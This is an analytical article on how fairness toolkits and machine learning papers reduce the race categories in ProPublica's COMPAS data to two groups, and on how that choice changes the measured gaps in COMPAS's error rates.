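IBM's toolkit AIF360, short for AI Fairness 360, has three loaders for the COMPAS dataset, and they treat race in three different ways. The one called `CompasDataset` works like this:

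1. It reads ProPublica's file of 7,214 people.
2. It applies the row filters that ProPublica used for its regression, which leaves 6,172.
3. It keeps ten columns about each person, among them age, sex, race, prior offences and the current charge, plus the label, two-year recidivism. No new arrest counts as the favourable outcome.
4. It compares each person's race with a list of privileged values, which by default contains only "Caucasian". Anyone whose value is on the list gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0.

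The toolkits measure disparities against a reference group, which they call the privileged group. Here it consists of 2,103 white defendants. The people coded 0, whom IBM labels "Not Caucasian", number 4,069, of whom 78 percent are Black and 13 percent Hispanic. Once the loader has replaced the names with numbers, no later calculation on the table can separate these people by race. A user can pass a different list of privileged values, but the result is still two groups. The current AIF360 documentation shows the same defaults as the older source code.

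The loader `load_preproc_data_compas` deletes everyone recorded as Native American, Hispanic, Asian or Other, which leaves 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Lale, another IBM library, calls this loader and also has its own version of the preprocessing for ProPublica's file on violent reoffending, so IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets* shows the steps. The code then sorts people into those with no prior offences, one to three, or more than three. It keeps only five features: sex, race, age band, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Someone with 4 prior offences and someone with 20 therefore get the same value for prior offences. Depending on the loader, two papers that both load COMPAS through AIF360 can use datasets that differ by 894 people and half of the features.

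Lale's version converts race to numbers only at the end, with 1 for "Caucasian" and 0 for anything else. By then, the only defendants who get a 0 are African-American, but the code still labels them "Not Caucasian". The same label covers five categories of people in one IBM loader and one category in another. IBM's programmers note that they adapted this preprocessing from a notebook in a repository named after the 2017 edition of NIPS, a machine learning conference. A choice that one research team made for its own experiment became a ready-made option in two IBM libraries.

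The third loader, `fetch_compas`, is in a part of AIF360 that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. It returns race in the six categories the sheriff's office recorded, unless the user turns on the `binary_race` option, which keeps only white and Black defendants. The documentation doesn't list row counts, but if the function applies ProPublica's filters, as `CompasDataset` does, it returns data on 6,172 people by default and 5,278 with the option on, minus a few with missing values.

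`CompasDataset` labels a Hispanic man in the Broward file "Not Caucasian", `load_preproc_data_compas` drops him, and `fetch_compas` keeps him as Hispanic. A researcher who writes "we used the COMPAS dataset from AIF360, with race as the protected attribute" has not told the reader which of the three they used. The white group is the same 2,103 people in all three cases, but the comparison group differs, which changes the size of the measured gap.

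Keeping six categories in the table also does not mean that researchers will compare six groups. A measure that compares one privileged group with everyone else still merges the other five categories, but later in the analysis and less visibly.

### Women as the privileged sex

`CompasDataset` lists women as privileged, which is unusual. IBM's loader for Adult, a census dataset on income, lists men. The documentation of `fetch_compas` warns that it codes female as 1 and male as 0, the opposite of the convention in other datasets.

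The choice makes sense based on arrests alone, but less so given the COMPAS scores. Among the 7,214 defendants, 64 percent of the women had the favourable outcome, no new arrest, compared with 53 percent of the men. But among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, 51 percent of the women had a new arrest, compared with 64 percent of the men. The tool therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's by Northpointe's own standard of equal predictive value.

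In a comment in Lale's code, IBM's programmers call it an "odd finding" that women are the privileged class when COMPAS itself predicted worse outcomes for women after controlling for other factors. They kept women as privileged, partly because AIF360 does, and added that the choice might be worth revisiting. The designation is defensible for a new model trained to predict arrests, but it would be misleading in an audit of Northpointe's scores, because the tool overstated women's risk. The AIF360 documentation shows how to make men the privileged group instead, but users have to know that there is a reason to do so.

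### How other code handles race

Zafar and colleagues published a loader, *load_compas_data.py*, with their methods for fair classification. It applies ProPublica's filters and then keeps only African-American and Caucasian defendants, with the comment "we will only consider blacks and whites for this analysis". The loader later checks that race fits into a single column of numbers, so it would stop with an error if someone removed the filter to keep all six categories. It also gives race to the classifier as one of five features.

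The R package mlr3fairness defines two versions of the COMPAS data in *R/compas.R*. The task `compas` has all 6,172 people and all six race categories, but its protected attribute is sex, although the developers remark that researchers more often use race. The task `compas_race_binary` uses race as the protected attribute and keeps only Black and white defendants, so a user who wants a ready-made task about race gets the filtered data. The developers write that the dataset should "not be used to benchmark new fairness algorithms" and that they include it to raise awareness of its problems.

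Responsibly keeps the original race categories. It treats the COMPAS rating as the prediction to examine, which suits an audit. However, its default outcome column records any later arrest, not just arrests within two years, so its base rates can differ from those of other toolkits even for the same people.

By default, Lale also returns 6,172 people with all six categories and uses Caucasian as the reference group. If the user sets the option `preprocess` to true, Lale instead calls AIF360's loader, which drops everyone in four of the six categories. IBM's description of the option says that race is encoded as 1 for Caucasian and 0 otherwise but doesn't mention the dropped categories, so a reader would reasonably expect 0 to include everyone who isn't Caucasian.

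Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing existing predictions, handles the dataset most fully. Its COMPAS demonstration uses all 7,214 people and counts true and false positives and negatives separately for each of the six categories. The demonstration calculates ratios relative to white defendants, the reference group its developers chose. By default, according to Aequitas's introductory guide, the program would have used the largest group, African-American defendants. The demonstration's charts of scores by race still omit the smaller groups and include only Black, white and Hispanic defendants. The developers also describe an option that hides groups below 5 percent of the sample. They write that it leaves two of the six race groups, but by their own counts it should leave four, since Hispanic defendants make up 8.8 percent of the file and the Other category 5.2 percent.

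Google's TensorFlow has a comparable tool, Fairness Indicators, which calculates error rates for each value of a chosen column, so it does not require exactly two groups. But a COMPAS notebook by TensorFlow's developers, which Intel republished as *Detecting Issues in Fairness by Generating Model Card from Tensorflow Estimators*, deletes everyone except Black and white defendants. The reason given in a code comment is "the distribution between races in this dataset". The code that builds the model still reserves six values for race, though only two remain in the data. The notebook also produces a model card, a short public description of the model, whose overview describes a dataset of about 11,000 defendants and does not mention the deletion. The notebook starts from a different file from the other loaders, on violent reoffending, so its results are not comparable with theirs.

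Not every toolkit supplies the COMPAS data. Fairlearn's user guide discusses Adult, a newer census dataset called ACSIncome, the Boston housing data and a set of hospital records of diabetes patients, but not COMPAS. A library for the programming language Julia does offer a version, which the manual page *Fairness Datasets* describes as having 6,907 rows and 8 features. That row count matches none of the versions that ProPublica released.

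The table gives the number of people before any loader drops rows with missing values.

| Code | People | What happens to race |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360, `CompasDataset` | 6,172 | Merging: Caucasian or "Not Caucasian" |
| AIF360, `load_preproc_data_compas` | 5,278 | Filtering: Black and white only |
| AIF360, `fetch_compas` | 6,172, if it uses ProPublica's filters | Six categories; filtering is optional |
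| Zafar and colleagues, *load_compas_data.py* | 5,278 | Filtering: Black and white only |
| mlr3fairness, `compas` | 6,172 | Six categories, but sex is the protected attribute |
| mlr3fairness, `compas_race_binary` | 5,278 | Filtering: Black and white only |
| Responsibly | 6,172 | Six categories |
| Lale, default | 6,172 | Six categories, Caucasian as reference |
| Lale, `preprocess` set to true | 5,278 | Filtering: Black and white only |
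| Aequitas demonstration | 7,214 | Six categories, Caucasian as reference |
| TensorFlow notebook, republished by Intel | Uses another file | Filtering: Black and white only |

Code written for different purposes tends to keep different numbers of race categories. Responsibly and Aequitas, which examine existing COMPAS scores, keep all six. The loaders that prepare data for training a new model with race as the protected attribute mostly end up with two.

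### What published papers did

Toolkit defaults make some choices easy, but they don't show what researchers actually did. For *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) checked the papers themselves. They used the selection rules of *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the survey that had found COMPAS in 81 papers. The rules covered papers from 2014 to June 2021 at fairness conferences such as FAccT and AIES, large machine learning and data mining conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and a list of related workshops. A paper qualified if its title contained a term such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit" and a manual check confirmed that it was about fairness. Simson and colleagues then kept only the papers that classify people using tabular data. Of these 142 papers, 69 used COMPAS.

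The first author and two research assistants read each paper, its supplements and any source code they could find, including code that the paper did not mention. For 59 of the 69 papers they could reconstruct what had happened to race. The group sizes here apply each choice to the file of 7,214 people, the version that Simson and colleagues used for their own comparison:

| Treatment of race | Papers | Resulting groups |
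|---|---|---|
| Kept only Black and white defendants | 35 | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white |
| Merged into white and other | 13 | 2,454 white, 4,760 other |
| Merged into Black and other | 5 | 3,696 Black, 3,518 other |
| Kept Black, white and Hispanic defendants | 2 | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white, 637 Hispanic |
| Deleted only Asian and Native American defendants | 1 | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white, 637 Hispanic, 377 Other |
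| Merged into Black, white and other | 1 | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white, 1,064 other |
| Merged into Black, white, Hispanic and other | 1 | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white, 637 Hispanic, 427 other |
| Kept all six categories | 1 | As recorded |
| Could not be reconstructed | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 59 papers whose grouping was clear, 53 (90 percent) ended up with two groups. Even if all ten unclear papers had kept six categories, which is unlikely, 53 would still be 77 percent of the total of 69. Only one paper demonstrably treated Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

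Filtering was about twice as common as merging (38 papers against 20), and the papers that merged categories did so in different ways. Of all these papers, 35 exclude the 637 Hispanic defendants, 13 group them with Black defendants, and 5 group them with white defendants. All of the papers could describe their experiment as a comparison by race on COMPAS, so a reader who compares two of their results may be comparing gaps between differently defined groups.

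The count covers conference and workshop papers, so it describes machine learning research and not criminology or law, although Flores and colleagues also kept only Black and white defendants. The first author checked only some of the assistants' entries for plausibility, but this matters less here because the treatment of race is usually a single line of code or a sentence in the text. Simson and colleagues also applied all the strategies to one version of the file, whereas the papers used several, so the real variety is greater than the table shows.

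The ten unclear papers are part of a wider problem with documentation. Across all the datasets in the survey, only 39 percent of uses came with source code for the analysis, and half of the prediction experiments left out information needed to tell which features the model used. In a separate test on a bank marketing dataset, differences in preparation of this kind were enough to change which models looked fairest.

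### Has the practice changed since 2021?

To check whether their findings still held, Simson and colleagues looked at every 2023 FAccT and ICML proceedings paper that had "fair" in the title and measured fairness between groups, whatever the task or type of data. COMPAS accounted for 8 of the dataset uses, or 12.5 percent, behind Adult with 13 and the new census-based Folktables datasets with 10. Its share in the older papers was 24.6 percent, but that sample included only tabular data and classification tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. COMPAS was still one of the field's standard datasets.

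Simson and colleagues concluded that data practices had largely stayed the same. Their check supports this for the choice of datasets and protected attributes. It did not cover how the 2023 papers recoded race, so it cannot show whether fewer of them reduced it to two groups. At least one 2023 paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, reduced race to white and non-white.

A sharp change is unlikely because researchers who call `CompasDataset` with its default settings still get "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian", and those who want all six categories from AIF360 have to know that `fetch_compas` exists.

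## What does the two-group version hide?

The size of the racial gap in the COMPAS dataset depends on how a researcher forms the two groups. ProPublica's published tables are enough to show this, because they list counts for all 7,214 defendants, for Black defendants and for white defendants, and subtraction gives the counts for everyone else.

### One set of scores, three gaps

| | All | Black | White | Everyone else |
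|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 2,681 | 990 | 1,139 | 552 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 1,282 | 805 | 349 | 128 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 1,216 | 532 | 461 | 223 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 2,035 | 1,369 | 505 | 161 |
| Total | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 | 1,064 |

Of the 1,064 people in the last column, 680 had no new arrest. COMPAS rated 128 of them higher risk, a false positive rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for white defendants. The other 384 had a new arrest. COMPAS rated 223 of them low risk, a false negative rate of 58.1 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for white defendants. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

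The three common ways of reducing the data to two groups treat the 1,064 defendants who are neither Black nor white differently. Filtering drops them. Splitting defendants into white and "Not Caucasian" groups them with Black defendants, and the combined group's false positive rate is (805 + 128) / (1,795 + 680), or 37.7 percent. Splitting defendants into Black and everyone else groups them with white defendants, and the combined group's rate is (349 + 128) / (1,488 + 680), or 22.0 percent.

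| Comparison | False positive rates | Gap in points | False negative rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white (filtering) | 44.8% and 23.5% | 21.4 | 28.0% and 47.7% | 19.7 |
| "Not Caucasian" and white (merging) | 37.7% and 23.5% | 14.2 | 33.0% and 47.7% | 14.7 |
| Black and everyone else (merging) | 44.8% and 22.0% | 22.8 | 28.0% and 50.7% | 22.7 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.) The scores and arrests are the same in all three rows. A researcher who switched from filtering to the "Not Caucasian" grouping would see the gap in false positive rates fall by a third without making anything fairer. AIF360 has a loader for each method, though its figures would differ slightly because it loads ProPublica's smaller sample of 6,172 people.

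### Deleting people and averaging them

Filtering to two groups removes 894 of the 6,172 people, or one in seven. A study that filters can't detect the tool's errors about them, and a model trained on the filtered data has no examples of them, although a county using the model would still have to score them. In the full file, the tool's errors are more lenient for the removed defendants than for white defendants, but the filtered data makes white defendants look like the group treated most leniently.

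Merging everyone who isn't white into a "Not Caucasian" group keeps all the defendants but replaces each racial group's error rates with an average. Black defendants make up 73 percent of the "Not Caucasian" people with no new arrest, so the merged false positive rate is 0.73 × 44.8 + 0.27 × 18.8, or about 37.7 percent. The tool errs more towards false positives for Black defendants than for white defendants, and more towards false negatives for the rest of the merged group, so averaging partly cancels these opposite differences.

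The average can also make a fairness method look more successful than it is. To bring the "Not Caucasian" false positive rate down to the white rate of 23.5 percent, a method would have to cut false positives from 933 to 580. It could do this by removing all 128 false positives among the non-Black members of the group and only 225 of the 805 among the Black members. The merged measure would then show no gap, while the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 32 percent, 9 points above the white rate. This is the extreme case, but the merged measure does not rule it out.

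Merging all non-Black defendants into one comparison group lowers that group's false positive rate and widens its gap with Black defendants. A reader who takes the 22.8 points for the gap between Black and white defendants will therefore overstate it a little.

### Splitting the 1,064

The "everyone else" column merges several racial categories. The Aequitas demonstration keeps all six categories and gives the counts needed to split that column. The brackets in this table show 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying rates that fit the counts reasonably well. I computed them with the Wilson method, which works better for small groups than the usual formula.

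| Category | People | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 44.8% (43 to 47) | 28.0% (26 to 30) | 63% |
| White | 2,454 | 23.5% (21 to 26) | 47.7% (45 to 51) | 59% |
| Hispanic | 637 | 21.5% (18 to 26) | 55.6% (49 to 62) | 54% |
| Other | 377 | 14.8% (11 to 20) | 67.7% (59 to 75) | 54% |
| Asian | 32 | 8.7% (2 to 27) | 33.3% (12 to 65) | 75% |
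| Native American | 18 | 37.5% (14 to 69) | 10.0% (2 to 40) | 75% |

Most of the pattern in the merged column comes from the Other category. Its false positive rate was 9 points lower than that of white defendants, and its false negative rate was 20 points higher. Hispanic defendants had about the same false positive rate as white defendants and a false negative rate 8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

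Higher-risk ratings were also least reliable for Hispanic and Other defendants. In each category, 54 percent of those rated higher-risk had a new arrest. Filtering therefore removes the two groups that fare worst among the four larger categories by Northpointe's own standard of equal predictive value. The tool is also worse at distinguishing defendants in these groups who had a new arrest from those who did not. White defendants with a new arrest were 29 percentage points more likely to have a higher-risk rating than white defendants without one. The difference was 27 points for Black defendants, 23 for Hispanic defendants and 18 for the Other category.

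The data on Native American and Asian defendants, the two smallest categories, support only modest conclusions. The false positive rate for Native American defendants is based on eight people with no new arrest, three of whom were rated higher-risk, so changing one rating would move the rate by 12.5 points. Estimating a rate of about 30 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 320 people with no new arrest. Broward's two years of scores include 23 Asian defendants with no new arrest, so reaching 320 at that pace would take about 28 years.

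In the 6,172-person sample, these groups are even smaller. ProPublica's trimming removed 7 of the 18 Native American defendants, or 39 percent, a much larger share than in any other category.

The ratings are a little more informative, because every member of a group has one. COMPAS rated 12 of the 18 Native American defendants (67 percent) higher risk, and even the low end of the confidence interval (44 percent) is above the 35 percent for white defendants. In the smaller sample, 15 of the 31 Asian defendants (48 percent) had the lowest score, 1, by Responsibly's count, compared with 605 of the 2,103 white defendants (29 percent). It is reasonable to say that Broward's Native American defendants had higher scores than its white defendants in those years and that its Asian defendants had lower ones. *Aequitas* (2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit of that name, similarly reports that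 COMPAS selected Native Americans disproportionately, though a reader of its charts would need to know that the group had 18 members. The data don't show whether those scores were too high, or whether the tool treats Native American defendants the same way elsewhere.

### ProPublica's regression for the other categories

ProPublica's regression covered all six race categories. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a medium or high score, relative to an otherwise similar white defendant. The last column gives the chance of such a score for a man who matches the regression's baseline defendant in everything but race.

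| Category | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds relative to a white defendant (95% interval) | Chance of a medium or high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Reference | 1 | 17.9% |
| Black | 0.477 (0.069) | 1.61 (1.41 to 1.84) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | −0.428 (0.128) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.84) | 12.4% |
| Other | −0.826 (0.162) | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.60) | 8.7% |
| Asian | −0.254 (0.478) | 0.78 (0.30 to 1.98) | 14.4% |
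| Native American | 1.394 (0.766) | 4.03 (0.90 to 18) | 46.7% |

Defendants in the Hispanic and Other categories were clearly less likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with similar records. ProPublica published the coefficients for both groups but based its story on the one for Black defendants. On the violence score, the coefficient for Hispanic defendants shrank to −0.064, and none of the four smaller categories differed reliably from white defendants.

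The regression uses broad age bands and lacks data on drug, schooling and work problems, which limits these estimates as well as the one for Black defendants.

A different method gives a similar ordering. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) fits a separate model of the decile score for each racial group and applies one group's model to another group's members. Under the model for white defendants, the average score would rise from 3.32 to 3.77 for Hispanic defendants and from 3.05 to 3.76 for the Other category, but fall from 5.28 to 4.78 for Black defendants. The analysis moved Asian and Native American defendants into Other because there were too few of them.

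Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reach the opposite result for Hispanic defendants. They estimate that, other things equal, Hispanic defendants score 5 to 9 percent higher than the rest of the population, and Black defendants 12 to 19 percent higher. They used three methods meant to isolate the effect of race: reweighting people so that the groups have similar characteristics, matching similar people, and a causal forest, which repeatedly splits the data into similar subgroups and compares people within them.

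The choice of reference group does not explain the disagreement. More than half of the non-Hispanic defendants in ProPublica's sample are Black, and Black defendants have higher scores, so comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else should make Hispanic defendants' scores look lower. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai list socioeconomic status and location among their controls. ProPublica's regression included neither, which may account for part of the difference. They also say COMPAS was trained on the Broward data, although Northpointe built the tool years earlier on other data. Lower scores for Hispanic defendants appear under two simpler methods with published inputs, so that finding is safer to rely on, but the question remains open.

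Their estimate for Black defendants compares them with all non-Black defendants. If their figure for Hispanic defendants is right, that comparison group includes people whose scores are also too high, so the estimate understates the gap with white defendants. If ProPublica's figure is right, the estimate overstates the gap.

### Hamilton's study of Hispanic defendants

*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) is the most detailed work on any of the smaller categories. It compares Hispanic defendants with everyone else in ProPublica's files, which cover 6,172 people for the general recidivism score and 4,020 for the violence score. The two groups did not differ significantly in age or sex, but Hispanic defendants had fewer prior offences and lower scores. Their rearrest rate was 20 percent lower than that of other defendants, and 41 percent lower for violent offences.

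Hamilton's main finding is that the score sorts Hispanic defendants poorly. Among people with a high score for general recidivism, 57 percent of Hispanic defendants had a new arrest, compared with 75 percent of other defendants. Hispanic defendants with a high score were hardly more likely to have a new arrest than those with a medium score. The average scores of Hispanic defendants with and without a new arrest differed by about one decile, compared with at least two for other defendants. On both scales, the AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people, was below 0.70 for Hispanic defendants and above it for everyone else.

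She then ran the psychologists' test for bias that Flores and colleagues had applied to Black and white defendants. On the general scale, Hispanic defendants were not significantly less likely to be rearrested than others with the same score (p = 0.38), but each extra decile raised their odds of rearrest by less than it raised others' odds (p = 0.015). On the violence scale, the increase per decile was similar for both groups, but Hispanic defendants had fewer violent arrests than others with the same score (p = 0.04). The results changed little when she controlled for sex, age and prior offences.

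The finding that the score overpredicts for Hispanic defendants is compatible with ProPublica's regression, in which they score lower than similar white defendants. When a score sorts a group poorly, a smaller share of the group's high scorers go on to have a new arrest, and a smaller share of those with a new arrest had high scores.

Some of Hamilton's results are based on few people. Her percentages imply that only about 45 Hispanic defendants had a high score for general recidivism. The interval around the 57 percent runs from about 42 to 70, which still excludes the 75 percent for other defendants. The violence results are much less reliable. She reports that the rate of violent rearrest among Hispanic defendants fell to zero at decile 7, rose at deciles 8 and 9, and fell to zero again at decile 10. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, tabulate the same file and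 count only 35 Hispanic defendants with a violent rearrest, so these swings between deciles mean little.

Hamilton also uses a merged group, comparing Hispanic defendants with all non-Hispanic defendants, 56 percent of whom are Black. She reports that, at the lower cutoff, the tool was about 50 percent more successful at identifying people with a new arrest among non-Hispanic defendants. In the 7,214-person file, the tool rated 64 percent of non-Hispanic defendants with a new arrest higher risk, compared with 44 percent of Hispanic ones. Among white defendants alone, it rated 52 percent higher risk, so more than half of the 20-point gap comes from the Black defendants in the comparison group.

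Hamilton concludes that the tool is unfair to Hispanic defendants under both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions. The evidence is good for Northpointe's, since a higher-risk rating was wrong more often for Hispanic defendants. It is weaker for ProPublica's. The tool failed to flag some Hispanic defendants who were later arrested, but that error spared them a higher-risk rating, and the false positive rate for Hispanic defendants was no higher than for white defendants. Hamilton thinks cultural differences that the score ignores quite likely explain the results, but the data contain no information on culture, and errors in how staff recorded ethnicity could produce some of the same pattern.

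### Race and sex together

A comparison by race alone can also hide differences within each race. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (Kobayashi and Nakao, 2020) illustrates this with invented loan decisions. The lender accepts 24 of 30 white men, 13 of 15 white women, all 6 non-white men and none of the 3 non-white women. The acceptance rate for non-white applicants is 81 percent of the white rate, and the rate for women is 87 percent of the rate for men. Both ratios are above 80 percent, which a common American rule of thumb treats as acceptable, even though the lender rejects every non-white woman.

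COMPAS shows a milder version of the same problem. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) searches the Broward data for the subgroups with the largest disparities. Among men with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 44 percent of the 1,168 Black men higher risk, compared with 19 percent of the 1,433 other men. Among white women with no new arrest, it rated about 29 percent higher risk overall, but the rate was 38 percent for those charged with a felony and 21 percent for those charged with a misdemeanour.

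In this sample of 6,172 people, the false positive rate is 42 percent for all Black defendants and 22 percent for all white defendants. This implies rates of about 36 percent for Black women and 20 percent for white men, though rounding could shift these by a few points. The overall racial gap of 20 points therefore averages a gap of about 24 points among men and one of about 7 among women. White women also had a higher false positive rate than white men.

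ProPublica also found that women were 19 percent more likely than men with similar records to get a medium or high score. In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, women averaged a score of 4.05 but would have averaged 3.60 under the model for men. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

For the violence score, Gursoy and Kakadiaris published counts for every combination of race and sex:

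| | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 33% (387 of 1,168) | 37% (231 of 618) |
| Black women | 23% (81 of 346) | 19% (19 of 100) |
| White men | 16% (157 of 972) | 26% (56 of 213) |
| White women | 13% (41 of 313) | 16% (8 of 49) |
| Hispanic men | 21% (56 of 264) | 15% (10 of 66) |
| Hispanic women | 9% (5 of 56) | 0% (0 of 5) |

COMPAS rated 66 Hispanic men as higher risk for violence, and the rating was wrong for 56 of them. Filtering the data to Black and white defendants removes all 66 men.

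Gursoy and Kakadiaris conclude that the disadvantage among Black defendants falls on the men, because the counts for Black women do not differ significantly from what would be expected if race and sex made no difference. But that test compares Black women with the average defendant, and the average includes Black men. Black women had a false positive rate 10 points higher than white women, a difference well beyond chance. The test also requires every group to have the same proportions of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so even a perfect predictor would fail it if the groups had different arrest rates.

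The two-group version also hides differences by age. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) checked 48 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 points above average, using a procedure that limits the expected share of mistaken flags to 10 percent. It flagged nearly every group under 25, regardless of race, and traced the excess among Black defendants to the younger ones. The same audit also checked for unusually low predictive values and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

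*Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) compared COMPAS with a count of prior offences, which performs about as well overall. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the count. A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy and one racial gap would not show this difference.

Each further division leaves fewer people in each group. The file for the violence score contains one Asian woman and no Native American women.

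## Is there a good reason to collapse the categories, and what can be done instead?

The best reason for reducing the race column to two groups is that some groups are very small. Nobody can estimate an error rate for Asian women from a file that contains only one. There are several other reasons, and together they make a stronger case than critics usually acknowledge, but they justify much less collapsing than researchers actually do.

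### The case for two groups

Rates for tiny groups are mostly noise. If COMPAS had the same 32 percent false positive rate for every race, the observed rate in a sample of 11 people with no new arrest would still be below 10 percent or above 50 percent about one time in five.

*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) shows how misleading such rates can be. Mickel trained six logistic regressions on the COMPAS dataset, each on a different selection of racial groups, and tested every model on all six categories. Accuracy was between about 62 and 70 percent for the four larger categories, but 100 percent for Asian and Native American defendants in all six models. The other percentages are consistent with a test set of one fifth of the 6,172 people, which would include about six Asian and two Native American defendants. If so, the 100 percent figures are weak evidence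 that the models predict recidivism well for these two groups.

Many methods also accept only two groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) reports that researchers often assume two groups to keep the theory feasible or the presentation easy to follow, and that most open-source fairness toolkits can't handle more. A researcher who wants to test ten methods on the same data has to use a format that all ten accept.

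New methods also need to be compared with old ones. If earlier papers reported a gap between Black and white defendants, a new paper that reports a gap across six groups can't show that its method did better.

ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants compared with white defendants. Researchers studying that accusation have a good reason to compare those two groups, and the history of American policing makes the comparison an obvious one.

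### The reasons researchers give

Researchers rarely argue in print for collapsing the categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discuss race, published at the fairness conference FAccT between 2018 and 2020. Twelve treated race only as an abstract variable, to be filled in later. Another 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes. Of these, eleven compared Black and white people, three compared white and non-white people, and two compared Black and non-Black people. Eight used more than two races, in nine different schemes. None used the exact census categories, and only three said how they had classified multiracial people.

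Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their choice. Some cited the data they had, earlier research or the relevance of the categories in the United States. Four gave technical reasons. In one of these, a 2019 comparison of fairness methods, Friedler and colleagues said they coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0 because some algorithms required a binary attribute. Another paper chose the scheme that court staff had recorded most consistently, a good reason that few others considered.

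The first author did all the coding. The study also covers only what the papers state, so some researchers may have had reasons that they left out for lack of space, but readers can't evaluate unstated reasons. Abdu and colleagues also worry that people can hide discrimination by choosing categories that show parity. In COMPAS, for example, comparing white with "Not Caucasian" defendants shrinks the gap in false positive rates by a third.

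### How far the reasons go

The argument that small groups give noisy rates applies only to the 42 Asian and Native American defendants among the 894 people whom filtering removes. The other 852 are in groups large enough to yield usable rates. Even for the 42, a researcher can report a count such as "3 of 8" with a wide uncertainty interval, which gives the reader more information than leaving them out.

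Mickel's experiment complicates the usual complaint that filtering makes models perform badly for the people left out of training. The model trained on everyone made correct predictions for 61.8 percent of Hispanic defendants, and the model trained only on Black and white defendants did so for 62.7 percent. If the test set had 102 Hispanic defendants, as the percentages suggest, the difference is one person. Mickel emphasises that accuracy for some groups varied almost three times as much between models as overall accuracy did, but for Hispanic defendants the whole range amounts to about three people. These models didn't use race as an input, and others might behave differently. In this experiment, filtering mainly harmed the evaluation, because a researcher who had also filtered the test data would not have known that the model did worse for Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

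If a method can handle only two groups, that is a reason to give it two, but researchers can still report errors for all six racial categories afterwards. Some methods that seem limited to two groups can also handle more. Zehlike and colleagues describe their compromise algorithm, FAIM, for two groups "for the simplicity of presentation" and write that it works just as well for more.

Comparison with earlier work is a good reason to include a two-group result, but it doesn't justify reporting only that result. This reason is also weaker than it seems, because the earlier papers formed their two groups in different ways.

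The best defence of filtering is that ProPublica compared Black and white defendants. This fits the standard that Abdu and colleagues propose, that any justification should centre on why the categories matter in the context. The defence works for a paper about the COMPAS dispute or about bias against Black defendants. It doesn't justify merging groups into "Not Caucasian", which pools Black defendants with people whom the tool rated more leniently than white defendants. It also doesn't work for a paper that offers a general method for removing racial bias and uses COMPAS as an example.

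### Measuring gaps across six groups

ProPublica's full file can be used to examine the alternatives because error counts are available for all six categories. It includes 18 Native American defendants, eight of whom had no new arrest. The trimmed sample includes 11, so the problems below would be worse there.

Y_k is the false positive rate of group k, n_k is the number of its members with no new arrest, K is the number of groups, and Ȳ is the average of the group rates. The false positive rate for all defendants is 32.3 percent.

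| Measure | Formula | Result for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | max Y_k − min Y_k | 36.2 points |
| Largest deviation | max \|Y_k − overall rate\| | 23.7 points |
| Spread, uncorrected | square root of V, where V = Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) | 13.7 points |
| Spread, corrected | square root of V − (1/K) Σ σ_k², where σ_k² = Y_k(1 − Y_k) / n_k | 11.4 points |

The toolkit Fairlearn uses the largest gap between groups, which is easy to understand. Here that is the gap of about 36 points between the false positive rates of Black defendants (44.8 percent) and Asian defendants (8.7 percent, or 2 people out of 23). One more false positive would change it to 31.8 points if the person were Asian, or 41.3 if the person were Native American. By the largest deviation, the tool treats Asian defendants most differently, although the difference is in their favour. An auditor who cares about wrongly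 high ratings should look for the highest rate, here that of Black defendants.

Pairwise comparison reports Y_j − Y_k for every pair of groups instead of a single summary number. Six categories make 15 pairs, nine of which include Asian or Native American defendants. The gap between Native American and white defendants is 14 points, with a standard error of 17, so the data are consistent with either a large bias against Native Americans or a bias in their favour. Even if no groups differed, 15 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce an average of about three false alarms in every four audits.

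Comparing each group with everyone else takes only six tests, but the reference group changes each time. The false positive rate for Hispanic defendants is 12 points below the rate for all other defendants but only 2 points below the rate for white defendants. Hamilton's comparison is distorted in the same way.

Lum, Zhang and Bower found a more general fault in summaries like the ones in the table. They overstate disparities, because chance differences between groups never cancel out in a maximum or a sum of squares. For the variance, the excess can be written exactly:

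expected variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + average of the groups' sampling variances

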